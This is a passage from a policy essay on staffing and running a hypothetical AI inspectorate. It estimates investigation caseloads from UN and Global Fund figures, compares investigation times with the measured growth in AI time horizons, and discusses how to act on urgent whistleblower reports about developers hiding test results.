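If an AI inspectorate received 500 reports a year, slightly more than the Global Fund's 416 in 2025, it would open about eight investigations at INT's rate of 1.5%. At the 23% rate that OIOS recorded outside peace operations, it would open 115.

These two rates are useful for planning a budget because real offices have worked at both. They are not a forecast, because the offices count reports differently and the number of cases they open partly depends on their capacity. An inspectorate with money for only ten investigations would have an opening rate of 2%, however good the reports were. The number of investigations could also exceed 115, since the 37% rate for peace operations would give 185.

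If each investigation took 11.4 months, as at OIOS, the inspectorate would have about eight cases open at any time at the low rate and about 109 at the high one. An investigator who could handle five at once would need one colleague in the first situation and 21 in the second. (The caseload of five is invented.)

The number of staff needed for screening would vary less. At one working day per report, 500 reports would occupy two to three full-time staff whatever the opening rate. At the low rate, the inspectorate would therefore need more people to screen reports than to investigate them. It could sensibly hire the screeners first and arrange to borrow investigators and engineers from member states, provided none of them worked on cases about their own country.

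### Eleven months and three doublings

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

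In November 2026, the best public AI models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for 11.4 months, the length of an average OIOS investigation, that limit would double just over three times, to about 240 hours, or six working weeks.

| Step | Time allowed or taken | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a critical safety incident under SB 53 | 15 days | 1.1 times |
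| Longest usual screening at the Global Fund | 8 weeks | 1.4 times |
| OIOS's target for a retaliation investigation | 120 days | 2.1 times |
| Average OIOS investigation | 11.4 months | 9 times |

A ninefold increase in the time horizon means that the developer would probably have replaced the model in a report before an investigation at OIOS's pace had finished. The inspectorate might then prove that the developer had hidden a test result for a model that nobody used any more. The finding could still justify a penalty, but it would come too late to prevent any harm. The increase does not mean nine times the danger, however, and the trend could slow down or speed up.

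Investigators can get faster. According to the United Nations, OIOS cut its average investigation time by almost four months in a single year. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles about once in four months.

A government with powers of compulsion can move faster still. California announced in August 2026 that it was formally investigating an incident involving OpenAI's models, and it served the company with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on 15 November, about three months after announcing the investigation, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A lawsuit only begins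 the process of proving such allegations in court.

### Handling urgent reports

An inspectorate could not complete every investigation quickly enough, so it would need to act on some reports before it knew whether they were true. SB 53 already separates urgent cases from others for developers, who normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident but only 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

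Suppose an engineer reports a deleted test nine days before her company releases a model. On the first day, a screener could ask her what the test was called, when she ran it and where the company keeps its backups. If she used an anonymous inbox, the site should tell her at the start to check back within a few hours. Baker and colleagues' scheduled visits would be too slow for this report unless one fell that week.

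The inspectorate could then repeat the test itself and order the developer to keep all its test records. Both steps would cost the developer little. Delaying the release would cost much more and should require stronger evidence.

Say that a week's delay would cost the developer $10 million and that releasing a model this dangerous would carry a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. If the inspectorate thinks the report has a 5% chance of being true, the expected damage is $5 million, and a delay is not worth it. If the repeated test raises that chance to 50%, the expected damage is $50 million, and it clearly is. (All these figures are invented, and money is a crude measure where lives are at risk.)

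A rival could also send false reports to disrupt a competitor's release. The inspectorate could limit the damage by making any emergency delay expire after a few days unless new evidence supported it. It should not ignore anonymous reports, because a frightened engineer and a malicious rival may both have reasons to hide their names.

Inspectors can expose an engineer by acting quickly on her report, especially if they ask for one particular test the morning after she writes to them. They could hide the reason for their visit by running a standard set of tests on every major model before release. They could likewise order several developers at once to keep records.

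INT can drop a case if it has no other way to protect a witness. An AI inspectorate might be unable to do that if thousands of lives were at risk. It should therefore warn people, before they report, that it may act without their consent in an emergency, although it will still try to keep their names secret. Some people will stay silent as a result. But it would be worse to promise never to act without consent and then break that promise in the first real emergency, because the people who relied on it would have had no chance to prepare.
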